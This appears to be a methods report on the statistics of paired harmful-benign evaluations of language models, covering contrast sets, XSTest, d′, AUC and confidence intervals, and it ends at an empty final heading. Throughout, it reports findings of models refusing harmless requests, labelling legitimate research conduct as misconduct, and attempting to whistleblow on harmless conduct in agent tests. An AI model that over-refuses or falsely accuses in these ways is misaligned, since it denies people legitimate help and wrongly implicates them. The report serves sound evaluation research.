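# Statistical rigor for paired harmful-benign evaluations of language models

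## What a paired harmful-benign evaluation measures

A paired harmful-benign evaluation tests how well a language model distinguishes wrongdoing from innocent conduct that resembles it. Evaluators give the model requests or situations of both kinds and record whether its responses differ. For example, they might check whether it refuses only the harmful requests, or reports only the wrongdoing. These tests can show whether safety training has improved a model's judgement or has only made it refuse more requests of both kinds. The results are usually a few percentages calculated from dozens or hundreds of prompts, so chance can affect them considerably.

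*Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) includes a pair in which a researcher asks an AI assistant to delete three samples from a dataset and rerun the statistics. In the harmful twin, the researcher calls the samples "almost certainly contaminated", but the lab notebook records no contamination and the analysis plan does not list it as a ground for exclusion. In the benign twin, the notebook has a timestamped note of contamination for each sample, and the registered plan allows exclusion on that ground. Deleting the samples pushes the result past the usual threshold for statistical significance in both twins, which differ only in what the notebook and plan contain.

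Suppose an evaluator used only the harmful twins. A model that checked the notebook would refuse and score 100%. So would a model that refused every request to delete data, or even every request of any kind. These models behave differently only on the benign twins, which the evaluator left out.

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation. On three general benchmarks of harmful requests, the model's average share of unsafe responses fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. The same version of the model also refused 74% of a set of harmless questions, up from 2% before training, which the harmful-request benchmarks do not measure.

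### Contrast sets and XSTest

Testing models on pairs of nearly identical examples predates concern about refusals. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) covers ordinary language tasks, where gaps in a dataset can let a model score well by using a shortcut. In one well-known dataset, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in the examples where it does, so a model can use them to guess the answer without understanding either sentence.

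Gardner and colleagues' remedy is to have an expert change a test item slightly, so that the right answer changes but the rest of the wording stays the same. For example, one caption correctly says that two similar chow dogs are face to face in a photograph, and the expert makes it false by changing "two" to "three". The resulting cluster of items around one original is called a contrast set. Gardner and colleagues built such sets for ten datasets, and model performance fell by as much as 25%. They also proposed a strict score, contrast consistency, which gives a model credit for a cluster only if it answers every item correctly. For a harmful-benign pair, the model must flag the harmful item and leave the benign one alone, so a model that refuses everything scores zero.

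*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to refusals. It also broadened the term "contrast set" to mean a whole collection of contrasting prompts, which is how this report uses it from here on. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types. Some use words with a second, violent meaning, while others ask about crimes in video games or for private details of fictional characters. The team made another 200 unsafe prompts through minimal edits to the safe ones, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

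XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones because the matching is only partly one to one. In six of the ten types, each safe prompt has its own unsafe counterpart, which makes 150 pairs. In the other four, two on discrimination and two on privacy, each unsafe prompt is matched to two safe ones, so 100 safe prompts share 50 unsafe counterparts. It is therefore a mistake to treat XSTest as 200 or 250 separate pairs. Many people avoid the problem by using only one side of the dataset. López-Ávila and colleagues, for example, ran the 250 safe prompts and took their harmful requests from elsewhere. This still gives a rate for each side, but the prompts are loosely matched at best, so a difference between the rates may come from topic or style as well as from harm.

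### Refusals, verdicts and reports

Here, "flag" means any positive response that a test can look for, such as a refusal, a verdict that something is wrong, or a report to an outside party.

The dataset pair above comes from Tripathi and colleagues' IntegrityBench, which tests a model's verdicts. It has 18 pairs, or 36 tasks. Each task has ten questions, each posed under five levels of pressure from colleagues or the institution, for a total of 1,800 prompts per model. In one question, the model classifies the situation as one of 18 types of misconduct or as legitimate conduct. Across 18 model variants, accuracy on that question averaged 71.9% for the misconduct tasks and 41.6% for their benign twins. Every wrong answer on a benign twin labels legitimate conduct as misconduct, so the models made this false accusation in 58.4% of benign cases on average.

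The choice of flag can matter as much as the choice of prompts. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) tested eight models on the same 1,350 prompts about research conduct, 1,080 improper and 270 benign. When asked to judge the requests, the models called 92% of the improper ones and about a quarter of the benign ones misconduct. When sent the requests directly, they refused 58% of the improper ones and 2% of the benign ones.

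Anthropic's researchers used an auditing tool named Petri to place models as agents inside fictional organizations. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri*, the models sometimes tried to blow the whistle on explicitly harmless conduct, such as discharging clean water into the ocean. An evaluation that counted only reports of real pollution would have missed these attempts.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

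Whatever the flag, each response falls into one of four cells.

| | Model flags | Model does not flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful prompt | Hit | Miss |
| Benign prompt | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate H is the number of hits divided by the number of harmful prompts. The false-alarm rate F is the number of false alarms divided by the number of benign prompts. The other two cells add no information, because misses are the remaining harmful prompts and correct rejections are the remaining benign ones. In medicine, H is called sensitivity and 1 − F is called specificity.

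Two numbers are awkward when one wants to know which of two models has the better judgement, because a model can buy a higher H by accepting a higher F. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, offers a way to separate the two things at work. It supposes that each prompt produces some amount of evidence of harm, a single number, and that the model flags whenever this number exceeds a threshold. Harmful prompts produce higher numbers on average. Both kinds vary, though, so there are two bell curves and they overlap. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and it measures discernment. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them is the criterion, c, and it measures caution. Both follow from H and F:

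d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

Take a model that flags 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of benign ones. Its d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56, and its c is −½ (1.28 − 1.28) = 0, meaning that the threshold sits exactly midway. Now lower the threshold by half a standard deviation, to c = −0.5. H rises to 0.96 and F to 0.22. Raise it instead to c = +0.5, and H drops to 0.78 and F to 0.04. These are three operating points of what is, on this theory, one and the same level of discernment: d′ is 2.56 at each of them. A model that flags harmful and benign prompts at the same rate has a d′ of 0 whatever that rate is. (A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z and needs a small correction first, and the formulas assume that the two curves are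 equally wide, which they may not be.)

Work on language models mostly uses these formulas. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) treats unsafe requests as the signal and explicit refusals as the positive response, as above. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), on models that predict their own refusals, uses the same sign for c, with negative values meaning a leaning towards the flag. The convention can differ elsewhere. In *Signal Detection Theory*, the vision scientist Michael Landy measures c from the centre of the no-signal curve, which would give 1.28 for the worked example instead of 0.

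The word "conservative" is even easier to misread. In signal detection it describes an observer with a positive c, who seldom flags anything, as in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), but people who work on AI safety tend to use it for a model that refuses a lot.

The XSTest results show what the formulas add. The rates below are the shares of unsafe and safe prompts that each model fully refused, according to Röttger and colleagues' annotators. The models date from 2023 and are included only to illustrate the arithmetic.

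| Model | H | F | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 99.5% | 38% | 2.9 | −1.1 |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 97.5% | 14% | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 23.5% | 0.8% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Mistral 7B, guardrail prompt | 87.5% | 9.6% | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 97.5% | 6.4% | 3.5 | −0.2 |

Llama 2 with its original system prompt scores higher than GPT-4 on the unsafe prompts alone. The order reverses by d′, because Llama 2 gets its extra two points of H from a threshold so low that it also refuses more than a third of the safe questions. The results also depend on what counts as a flag. Röttger and colleagues recorded partial refusals separately, and with those included, the same Llama 2 refuses 100% of the unsafe prompts and 59.6% of the safe ones.

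The hit rate can fall while discernment improves. López-Ávila and colleagues also built their own test of political prompts, with 1,539 harmful and 1,539 benign. Adding harmful-benign pairs to the training data cut refusals of benign prompts from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of harmful prompts fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. Measured on harmful prompts alone, the model got four points worse, but d′ rose from 1.8 to 2.9.

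Meguimtsop and Acuna's results suggest that models separate harmful from benign requests about equally well by verdict and by refusal, but have a much higher threshold for refusing than for disapproving. The paper reads the gap between the 92% of harmful requests flagged by verdict and the 58% refused as models recognizing misconduct and then helping anyway. But the verdicts give a d′ of about 2.1 and the refusals about 2.3, while c rises from −0.4 to 0.9. These estimates are rough, because they pool eight models and the paper gives the false-alarm rate for verdicts only as about one in four.

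### AUC

H and F describe a model at one threshold. If the evaluator has a graded score for each prompt, such as the model's estimate of the probability that the prompt is harmful, they can compute AUC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a model that can't distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones and 1 for a model that scores every harmful prompt above every benign one.

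Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and their benign twins score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine ways to match a harmful prompt with a benign one (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, which plots H against F as the threshold moves from high to low. The area beneath it equals this probability, as Landy proves. Under the two-bell-curve theory, AUC is also the area under the standard normal curve to the left of d′ divided by the square root of 2, so the model with a d′ of 2.56 should have an AUC of about 0.965. With only yes-or-no flags, one can compute just the average of H and 1 − F, which is 0.90 for that model, so an AUC from flags is not comparable to an AUC from graded scores.

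AUC ignores which prompts are paired. In the example, all three harmful prompts scored higher than their benign twins, and the only benign prompt to outscore a harmful one came from a different pair. Such reversals between pairs are common when some topics sound more alarming than others. A model may score every question about poisons above every question about tax and still rank the twins correctly within each topic. The choice between AUC and within-pair accuracy depends on the use. AUC is the relevant figure for a filter that applies a single threshold to all traffic.

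### Two kinds of pairing

The word "paired" has two meanings in this field, and papers often use both. Twin pairing compares one model's responses to a harmful prompt and its benign counterpart. Model pairing compares responses to the same prompt from two models, or from one model under two conditions.

Twin pairing is meant to test whether a model has discernment. It shows how often the model handles both twins in a pair correctly, which H and F alone do not determine. With 100 pairs, H = 0.90 and F = 0.10, that number is 90 if the misses and false alarms all fall in the same pairs, and 80 if no pair contains both.

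Model pairing tests whether model A does better than model B. If both models answer the same prompts, a hard prompt is hard for both, so its difficulty largely drops out of the comparison. McNemar's test uses only the discordant items, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Tripathi and colleagues used it to compare nine models with and without extended reasoning and found no significant effect in seven. Their "matched pairs" are pairs of model variants, not the paired tasks in the benchmark.

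A study can have either kind of pairing without the other. Running two models on the same list of purely harmful requests pairs the models but includes no twins. The comparison may measure very precisely which model refuses more, but it doesn't show which has better judgement. Running one model on a contrast set gives twins but no second model to compare. When two models are run on the same contrast set, each harmful-benign pair yields four linked responses, and an analysis that treats the four as unrelated will misstate its uncertainty.

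### The statistical vocabulary

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the score from one sample of prompts and the score that infinitely many similar prompts would give. For a proportion p from n independent prompts, it is roughly the square root of p(1 − p)/n, so quadrupling the number of prompts halves it. For example, a hit rate of 0.90 has a standard error of 0.06 with 25 harmful prompts and 0.03 with 100.

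A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Meguimtsop and Acuna reworded 32 improper requests from instructions into questions about whether the act was acceptable. Refusals rose by 36 percentage points, with an interval from 29.7 to 42.2, so the direction is clear and the size is known to within about six points. With another rewording, which passed their checks for only 13 prompts, refusals fell by 3 points. The interval ran from −9.6 to 5.8, which is compatible with a sizeable drop, a modest rise or no effect.

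A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Power is the probability that a study will reach significance when there is a real difference of some stated size. A statistical test is a kind of detector, and Landy points out that its outcomes fall into the same four cells as the table above. The significance level (here 0.05) is the test's false-alarm rate, and power is its hit rate. A study with low power will usually miss a real difference between models, so a finding of "no significant difference" from such a study is weak evidence that the models are alike.

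### Why the prompts are a sample

If a model flags 16 of the 18 harmful twins in a set and gives the same answers each time, its hit rate on that set is 16/18, and no interval is needed to describe it.

That is correct for a claim about those 18 prompts, but hardly anyone wants to make that claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. In ExecutiveGov's summary, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions. A statement that a model can distinguish misconduct from proper research practice is about generalized accuracy. A different set of 18 pairs would have been equally justified, and the model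 would have scored somewhat differently on it. The standard error estimates how much such scores would vary. Statisticians would call this variation item noise, and it remains even if the model is perfectly consistent from run to run.

The population is vague because people write contrast sets rather than drawing them at random from a list of all possible pairs. The usual formulas treat the prompts as a random draw from everything the same people might have written by the same method, which can overstate or understate the uncertainty. Röttger and colleagues deliberately varied the vocabulary and syntax of their prompts within each type, which tends to make the scores vary less than the formulas predict. Prompts from a small team also share habits of phrasing and ideas of what wrongdoing looks like, and no standard error accounts for those. Gardner and colleagues hold that contrast sets have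 only negative predictive power. Failure shows that a model draws the line in the wrong place, but success cannot confirm that the line is right, because no set covers every case near it. A confidence interval around a high score accounts for chance in which prompts were written, but not for the kinds of cases the set misses.

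## Confidence intervals for hit rates, false-alarm rates and d′

The usual 95% interval for a hit rate, called the normal or Wald interval, is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations are approximately normally distributed. With 18 or 25 prompts, the approximation is often poor.

A model that flags 16 of 18 harmful twins has a hit rate of 0.89 with a standard error of 0.074, so the normal interval runs from 0.74 to 1.03, although no rate can exceed 1. If a model flags all 18, the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) is zero because p is 1. The interval then runs from 1 to 1, even though 18 prompts cannot establish that the model never misses.

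The normal interval is unreliable partly because its width depends on the observed rate, which may be better than the true rate by chance. The interval is also symmetrical, but when the true rate is near 1, observed rates can fall much further below it than they can rise above it. These problems affect safety tests, which often give rates near 0 or 1, more than an exam with scores around 60%. If a model's true hit rate is 0.95 and the test has 25 harmful prompts, the model will flag all 25 about 28% of the time. The normal interval is then the single point 1, which excludes the true rate. Overall, this "95%" interval contains the true rate in only about 72% of such tests.

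### Wilson, beta and exact intervals

The Wilson interval (1927) calculates the standard error from each candidate true rate instead of from the observed rate. It includes every candidate whose distance from the observed rate is at most 1.96 of these standard errors. For 18 flags out of 18, a true rate of 0.85 has a standard error of 0.084. The observed rate of 1 is 1.8 standard errors away, so 0.85 is in the interval. A true rate of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.094, which puts the observed rate 2.1 standard errors away, so 0.80 is excluded. The interval's lower limit is 0.82.

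Nobody has to search through candidates, because the condition is a quadratic equation with a known solution. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which recommends the method for AI agents, gives it in this form, with z = 1.96:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

The centre is the rate after adding about 1.92 flags and 1.92 non-flags to the data, so it lies closer to one half than the observed rate does. The term z²/4n² keeps the width above zero when p is 0 or 1.

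A Bayesian beta interval gives similar results by a different method. It starts with a prior, a distribution describing what the evaluator believes about the rate before the test. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely under the prior, then after s flags in n prompts the rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of that distribution. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval, which is slightly different from what a confidence interval means.

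The Clopper-Pearson interval, or exact interval, uses no approximation. It excludes a candidate rate only if that rate would produce a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time. This guarantees at least 95% coverage, meaning that at least 95% of such intervals contain the true rate, but the intervals are usually a little wider than necessary.

| Flags | Normal | Wilson | Beta | Clopper-Pearson |
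| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 of 18 | 0.74 to 1.03 | 0.67 to 0.97 | 0.67 to 0.97 | 0.65 to 0.99 |
| 18 of 18 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| 0 of 20 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.16 | 0.00 to 0.16 | 0.00 to 0.17 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.82 to 0.95 |

So a model with no false alarms on 20 benign prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of 16%. (The rule of three, a shortcut for tests with no errors, comes up again under sample size.)

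### How often the intervals are right

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each one they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated this five times, then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

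The normal interval's coverage was too low at every sample size. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. That shortfall is modest, but it is averaged over all true rates, most of which are far from 0 or 1. The Wilson and beta intervals stayed close to their nominal coverage throughout. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one and found Clopper-Pearson intervals too wide.

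They advise against normal approximations with fewer than a few hundred items. They left the threshold vague on purpose because no fixed sample size marks where the approximations become reliable, and the better methods are as easy to compute and no worse on large tests. They also warn against using the size of a whole benchmark to justify an approximation for its parts. XSTest has only 25 safe prompts of each type, so the false-alarm rate for a single type, such as questions about crimes in video games, is a small-sample estimate.

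The beta interval depends on the prior, which is a possible objection to using it. Bowyer and colleagues checked this by simulating models that were mostly good or mostly bad while still analysing them with the flat prior. The beta interval's coverage generally stayed at or above that of the normal interval.

Other simulations also support replacing the normal interval but differ slightly on the replacement. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that Wilson coverage is usually within 2.5 points of 95% but drops to 89% in the worst case, with 11 items and a true rate of 0.95. It prefers the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds roughly two flags and two non-flags to the data and then applies the normal formula. Coverage for that method never fell below 92.5%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust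 the Results*, simulated tests of fewer than 100 items and chose the Wilson interval for yes-or-no outcomes. His software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. The choice among these methods rarely changes a limit by more than two or three points, which is small compared with the width of the intervals.

A confidence interval also accounts only for the sources of random variation sampled in the data. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) reports how often certain behaviours appeared in 30 responses from each of several models. It uses Wilson intervals because so many of the counts were 0 or 30. The interval is 0 to 0.114 for 0 out of 30, and 0.886 to 1 for 30 out of 30. All the responses were to a single scenario, so the intervals describe how a model would respond to that scenario if it were repeated. The paper notes that they don't support conclusions about other scenarios.

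### A standard error for d′

An interval for d′ has to combine the uncertainty in H with the uncertainty in F. The standard formula comes from a 1967 paper by Gourevitch and Galanter:

variance of d′ ≈ H(1 − H) / (N_harmful × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (N_benign × φ(z(F))²)

Here N_harmful and N_benign are the numbers of harmful and benign prompts, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the 95% interval is d′ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

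The first half of the formula is the variance of z(H). The variance of the hit rate is H(1 − H)/N_harmful, and dividing it by φ(z(H))² converts it from the scale of proportions to the z scale, in which d′ is measured. The conversion is needed because the same change in H shifts z more when H is near 0 or 1 than when it is near 0.5. Raising a hit rate from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.025 to z, from 0.90 to 0.91 adds 0.059, and from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.27. The second half of the formula is the variance of z(F), calculated the same way. Adding the two variances assumes that the errors in H and F are independent.

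A hit rate near 1 has a smaller standard error than one near 0.5, but a larger one after conversion to z. With the same number of prompts, the variance of z(H) is about nine times as large at H = 0.99 as at H = 0.50. Measuring d′ to a given precision therefore takes more prompts for a better model.

For a model with H = 0.90 and F = 0.10, z(H) is 1.28 and φ(1.28) is 0.1755. The first term is 0.09/(N × 0.0308), or 2.92/N. The second term is the same by symmetry, so with N pairs the variance of d′ is 5.84/N.

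| Pairs | Standard error of d′ | 95% interval around 2.56 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.48 | 1.6 to 3.5 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 2.1 to 3.0 |
| 400 | 0.12 | 2.3 to 2.8 |

The interval for 25 pairs is wide enough to contain every XSTest result in the earlier table, from Mistral 7B without a system prompt (1.7) to GPT-4 (3.5). A 25-pair test therefore could not show which of these very different models this one resembles. A hit rate of exactly 0.90 is also impossible with 25 prompts. The nearest results are 22 hits with 3 false alarms, for a d′ of 2.35, and 23 hits with 2 false alarms, for a d′ of 2.81, so changing one answer in each set of prompts shifts d′ by almost half a standard deviation.

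Adding only harmful or only benign prompts narrows the interval for d′ only up to a point. Harmful prompts are often harder to write or more sensitive to share, so an evaluator might have 25 of them and 400 benign ones. The 95% interval for the same model would run from about 1.9 to 3.3. This is only a quarter narrower than with 25 prompts of each kind, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 25 harmful prompts.

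The formula also gives an interval for the criterion, c. Since c is minus half the sum of z(H) and z(F), its standard error is half that of d′. In the 25-pair example, c is 0 ± 0.47.

In real results, the hit rate and false-alarm rate can contribute very unequally to the variance of d′. On XSTest, GPT-4 has a d′ of 3.5, with an interval of about 3.0 to 3.9, while Llama 2 with its original system prompt has a d′ of 2.9, with an interval of about 2.2 to 3.6. About 95% of the variance in Llama 2's d′ comes from the hit rate, because there was only one unsafe prompt that it did not fully refuse. If it had missed one more, its d′ would have been 2.6. The overlap between the two intervals does not settle whether GPT-4 is better at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. Both models answered the same prompts, so that question calls for a paired comparison.

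Twins raise a similar complication within one model. If the model tends to flag both twins of an alarming topic or neither, H and F rise and fall together and the formula overstates the uncertainty in d′. (Paired methods, which come later, deal with this covariance.)

### Where the formula fails

Jeff Miller (1996) checked the formula by exact calculation in *The sampling distribution of d'*. If the prompts are independent, the number of hits and the number of false alarms each follow a binomial distribution. With 25 harmful and 25 benign prompts, there are 26 possible hit counts and 26 possible false-alarm counts, or 676 combinations. A computer can calculate the d′ and the probability of each combination, which gives the complete distribution of observed d′ for a given true d′ without simulation or a normal approximation.

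Miller found the usual interval quite accurate for observed values of d′ up to 2.5, provided there are more than 50 to 100 trials (here, prompts) of each kind. It is sometimes accurate with fewer. For an observed d′ of 2.5 from 32 trials of each kind, the exact upper limit is 3.32 and the formula gives 3.33. The gap is wider for an observed d′ of 3 from the same number of trials, where the exact limit is 3.82 and the formula gives 3.95. The formula can also understate the variance by about 10%, even in fairly large tests.

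These variance figures make the formula look more accurate than it is in practice, because Miller put the true hit and false-alarm rates into it, and evaluators have only the observed rates. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, simulated the use of observed rates, with 100,000 repetitions of each of 72 combinations of d′, criterion and test size. When d′ was 3, the criterion was half a standard deviation off centre and there were 30 trials of each kind, the Gourevitch-Galanter formula overstated the variance by 140% on average. The formula divides by φ², so when chance pushes an observed rate close to 0 or 1, φ becomes tiny and the estimated variance becomes very large. Miller's exact method, also with observed rates, was never off by more than 18%.

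Many tests of language models have a d′ near 3, an off-centre criterion and a few dozen prompts. The formula is fine when d′ is low, since Suero and colleagues found that the methods performed similarly when d′ was 1 or less. They found the same at every d′ they tried when the criterion was central and there were 50 or 80 trials of each kind.

Both methods apply to a single observer. Botella and Suero (2019), in *Recovering the variance of d' from hit and false alarm statistics*, warn against applying them to counts pooled from several people, who are likely to differ in discernment and in caution. The same warning applies to pooled models. Meguimtsop and Acuna's eight models gave about 8,640 verdicts on improper requests and 2,160 on benign ones. From those counts, the formula gives the overall d′ of 2.1 a margin of error of only 0.07. That would be reasonable if the eight models were one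 model and the repeated prompts were new ones. Botella and Suero suggest comparing how much the hit rates vary between observers with how much the binomial distribution predicts. If they vary significantly more, the formula does not apply to the pooled data.

### Perfect scores

This arithmetic fails when a model makes no errors on the harmful prompts or none on the benign ones. The normal curve never reaches zero, so no point on it has all of the area to its left. Therefore z(1) is infinite, z(0) is minus infinity, and a model with a hit rate of 1 has an infinite d′ even if it also flags half of the benign prompts.

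An infinite d′ is more plausibly the result of a lucky run, particularly in a small test, than of two bell curves that do not overlap at all. A model with a true hit rate of 0.90 flags every harmful prompt about 43% of the time in a test with 8 of them, about 7% of the time with 25, and about once in 38,000 tests with 100.

Researchers commonly handle rates of 0 and 1 in one of two ways. The 1/(2N) rule replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of harmful prompts for the hit rate and benign prompts for the false-alarm rate. This is equivalent to counting half a prompt as having the opposite outcome. Other rates stay the same. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections), even when neither rate is 0 or 1. The hit rate becomes (hits + 0.5)/(N_harmful + 1), and the false-alarm rate becomes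 (false alarms + 0.5)/(N_benign + 1). *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* and *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* use the log-linear rule.

For a perfect score, the two rules give nearly the same result. A hit rate of 25 out of 25 becomes 0.980 under the 1/(2N) rule and 0.981 under the log-linear rule. They differ more on imperfect scores, which only the log-linear rule changes. If a model flags 24 of 25 harmful prompts and none of 25 benign ones, its d′ is 3.80 under the 1/(2N) rule and 3.64 under the log-linear rule.

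Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the log-linear and 1/(2N) rules in simulations. He varied the true d′ from 0 to 3, the false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.95 and the number of trials from 20 to 400, and ran 10,000 simulated experiments for each combination. The log-linear rule usually came closer to the true value and, when it was off, always underestimated it. The 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction. With a true d′ of 3, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and 100 trials in total, the average estimate was 3.12 under the 1/(2N) rule and 2.98 under the log-linear rule.

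The errors were largest for observers who said yes to nearly everything. With a true d′ of 1, a false-alarm rate of 0.95 and 100 trials, the average estimate under the 1/(2N) rule was 0.56. Such an observer has a true hit rate above 0.99 and gets a perfect hit rate in most experiments, so the correction rather than the data determines most of the estimates. With 400 trials, the average rose to 0.95.

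Suero and colleagues prefer the 1/(2N) rule, citing Helena Kadlec's objection that Hautus's conditions were unrealistically extreme. People in a laboratory seldom say yes 95% of the time. Language models have more extreme criteria, with c ranging from −1.1 to 1.6 in the XSTest table. Hautus also ran a second set of simulations with a central criterion, and the log-linear rule did better there too. It therefore seems the safer default for language models, and its tendency to underestimate d′ suits a safety claim.

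### Bias and the size of the test

Either correction makes the average d′ depend on how long the test is, and Miller's exact tables show the size of this effect. The table below gives the average observed d′ when the criterion is central and the 1/(2N) rule handles perfect scores.

| True d′ | 8 of each kind | 32 of each kind | 128 of each kind | 512 of each kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
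| 2 | 2.04 | 2.08 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 3.14 | 3.05 | 3.01 |
| 4 | 2.93 | 3.88 | 4.12 | 4.03 |
| 5 | 3.03 | 4.19 | 4.94 | 5.11 |

With 8 harmful and 8 benign prompts, the average estimated d′ is between 2.6 and 3.0 for models whose true d′ is 3, 4 or 5. With 512 of each, the average estimate for each model is close to its true d′.

When the true d′ is 3, for example, the average estimate is too low on short tests, rises above 3 as tests get longer, and then settles toward 3. Miller attributes this to two opposing effects. A longer test has a higher maximum d′, which allows higher estimates, but it also makes a perfect score less likely.

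Leaving out perfect scores, or rerunning the test until the model makes a mistake, biases the estimate of d′. With 8 trials of each kind and a true d′ of 3, the average estimate is 2.06 when perfect scores are excluded and 2.64 when they are counted as half an error. When Miller used one ten-thousandth of an error instead, the average rose to 5.73. An evaluator with 8 prompts of each kind could therefore report a d′ anywhere from about 2 to almost 6 for the same model, depending on how they handle perfect scores.

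Miller recommends running enough trials that the choice of convention hardly matters. For an accurate average, 50 to 100 trials of each kind are probably enough if d′ is below 3, but values near 5 need up to 1,000. The variance is harder to estimate accurately, and for this he recommends at least 60 trials of each kind when d′ is between 0 and 2, and at least 100 to 200 when it is between 2 and 3.

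A small variance in the observed d′ does not mean the estimate is accurate. With 8 trials of each kind, the exact variance of the observed d′ is 0.015 when the true d′ is 5, compared with 0.26 when it is 2.5. The stronger model's score varies so little because almost every test ends in a perfect score, which the correction turns into the same d′ every time, about 2 units below the true value.

### The ceiling on d′

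Any correction caps d′ at a value that depends only on the number of prompts. Under the log-linear rule, a flawless model has a corrected hit rate of (N_harmful + 0.5)/(N_harmful + 1) and a corrected false-alarm rate of 0.5/(N_benign + 1).

| Harmful prompts | Benign prompts | d′ of a flawless model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 20 | 3.57 |
| 18 | 18 | 3.88 |
| 25 | 25 | 4.14 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.16 |
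| 200 | 250 | 5.69 |

A model that makes no mistakes on 8 harmful and 20 benign prompts has corrected rates of 8.5/9 = 0.944 and 0.5/21 = 0.024. Their z-scores are 1.59 and −1.98, which gives a d′ of 3.57. With 200 harmful and 250 benign prompts, as in XSTest, the same perfect performance gives a d′ of 5.69. A published d′ of 3.6 could therefore come from a model that made no mistakes on a tiny test or from one that made quite a few on a large test. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* includes a comparison on 8 unsafe and 20 safe prompts, and a later section examines rankings from a test that small.

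Near the ceiling, a single answer can change d′ substantially. If the model misses one of the 8 harmful prompts, its d′ falls from 3.57 to 2.95. With 200 harmful prompts, one miss lowers d′ less, from 5.69 to 5.31, but that is still a large change for one answer in 450.

Comparisons between tests of different lengths can show false differences even when few models reach the ceiling. Miller simulated 5,000 experiments, each with 40 subjects who all had a true d′ of 2.56. Half of the subjects did 20 trials of each kind and the other half did 80. Miller compared the two groups at the 0.05 level with a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. Since true d′ was the same in both groups, the group with the shorter test should have scored significantly higher in 2.5% of experiments and significantly lower in another 2.5%, but it scored significantly higher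 in 8.8%.

The same thing could happen if one laboratory tested its models on 20 pairs and another on 80. At this level of discernment, the shorter test gives slightly higher scores on average, and with enough models the difference becomes statistically significant. For stronger models, the shorter test gives lower scores because it caps d′ at a lower value. A simple precaution is to compare d′ only between tests that have the same number of harmful prompts and the same number of benign prompts, for instance by scoring every model on the items that all of them answered.

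### What to report

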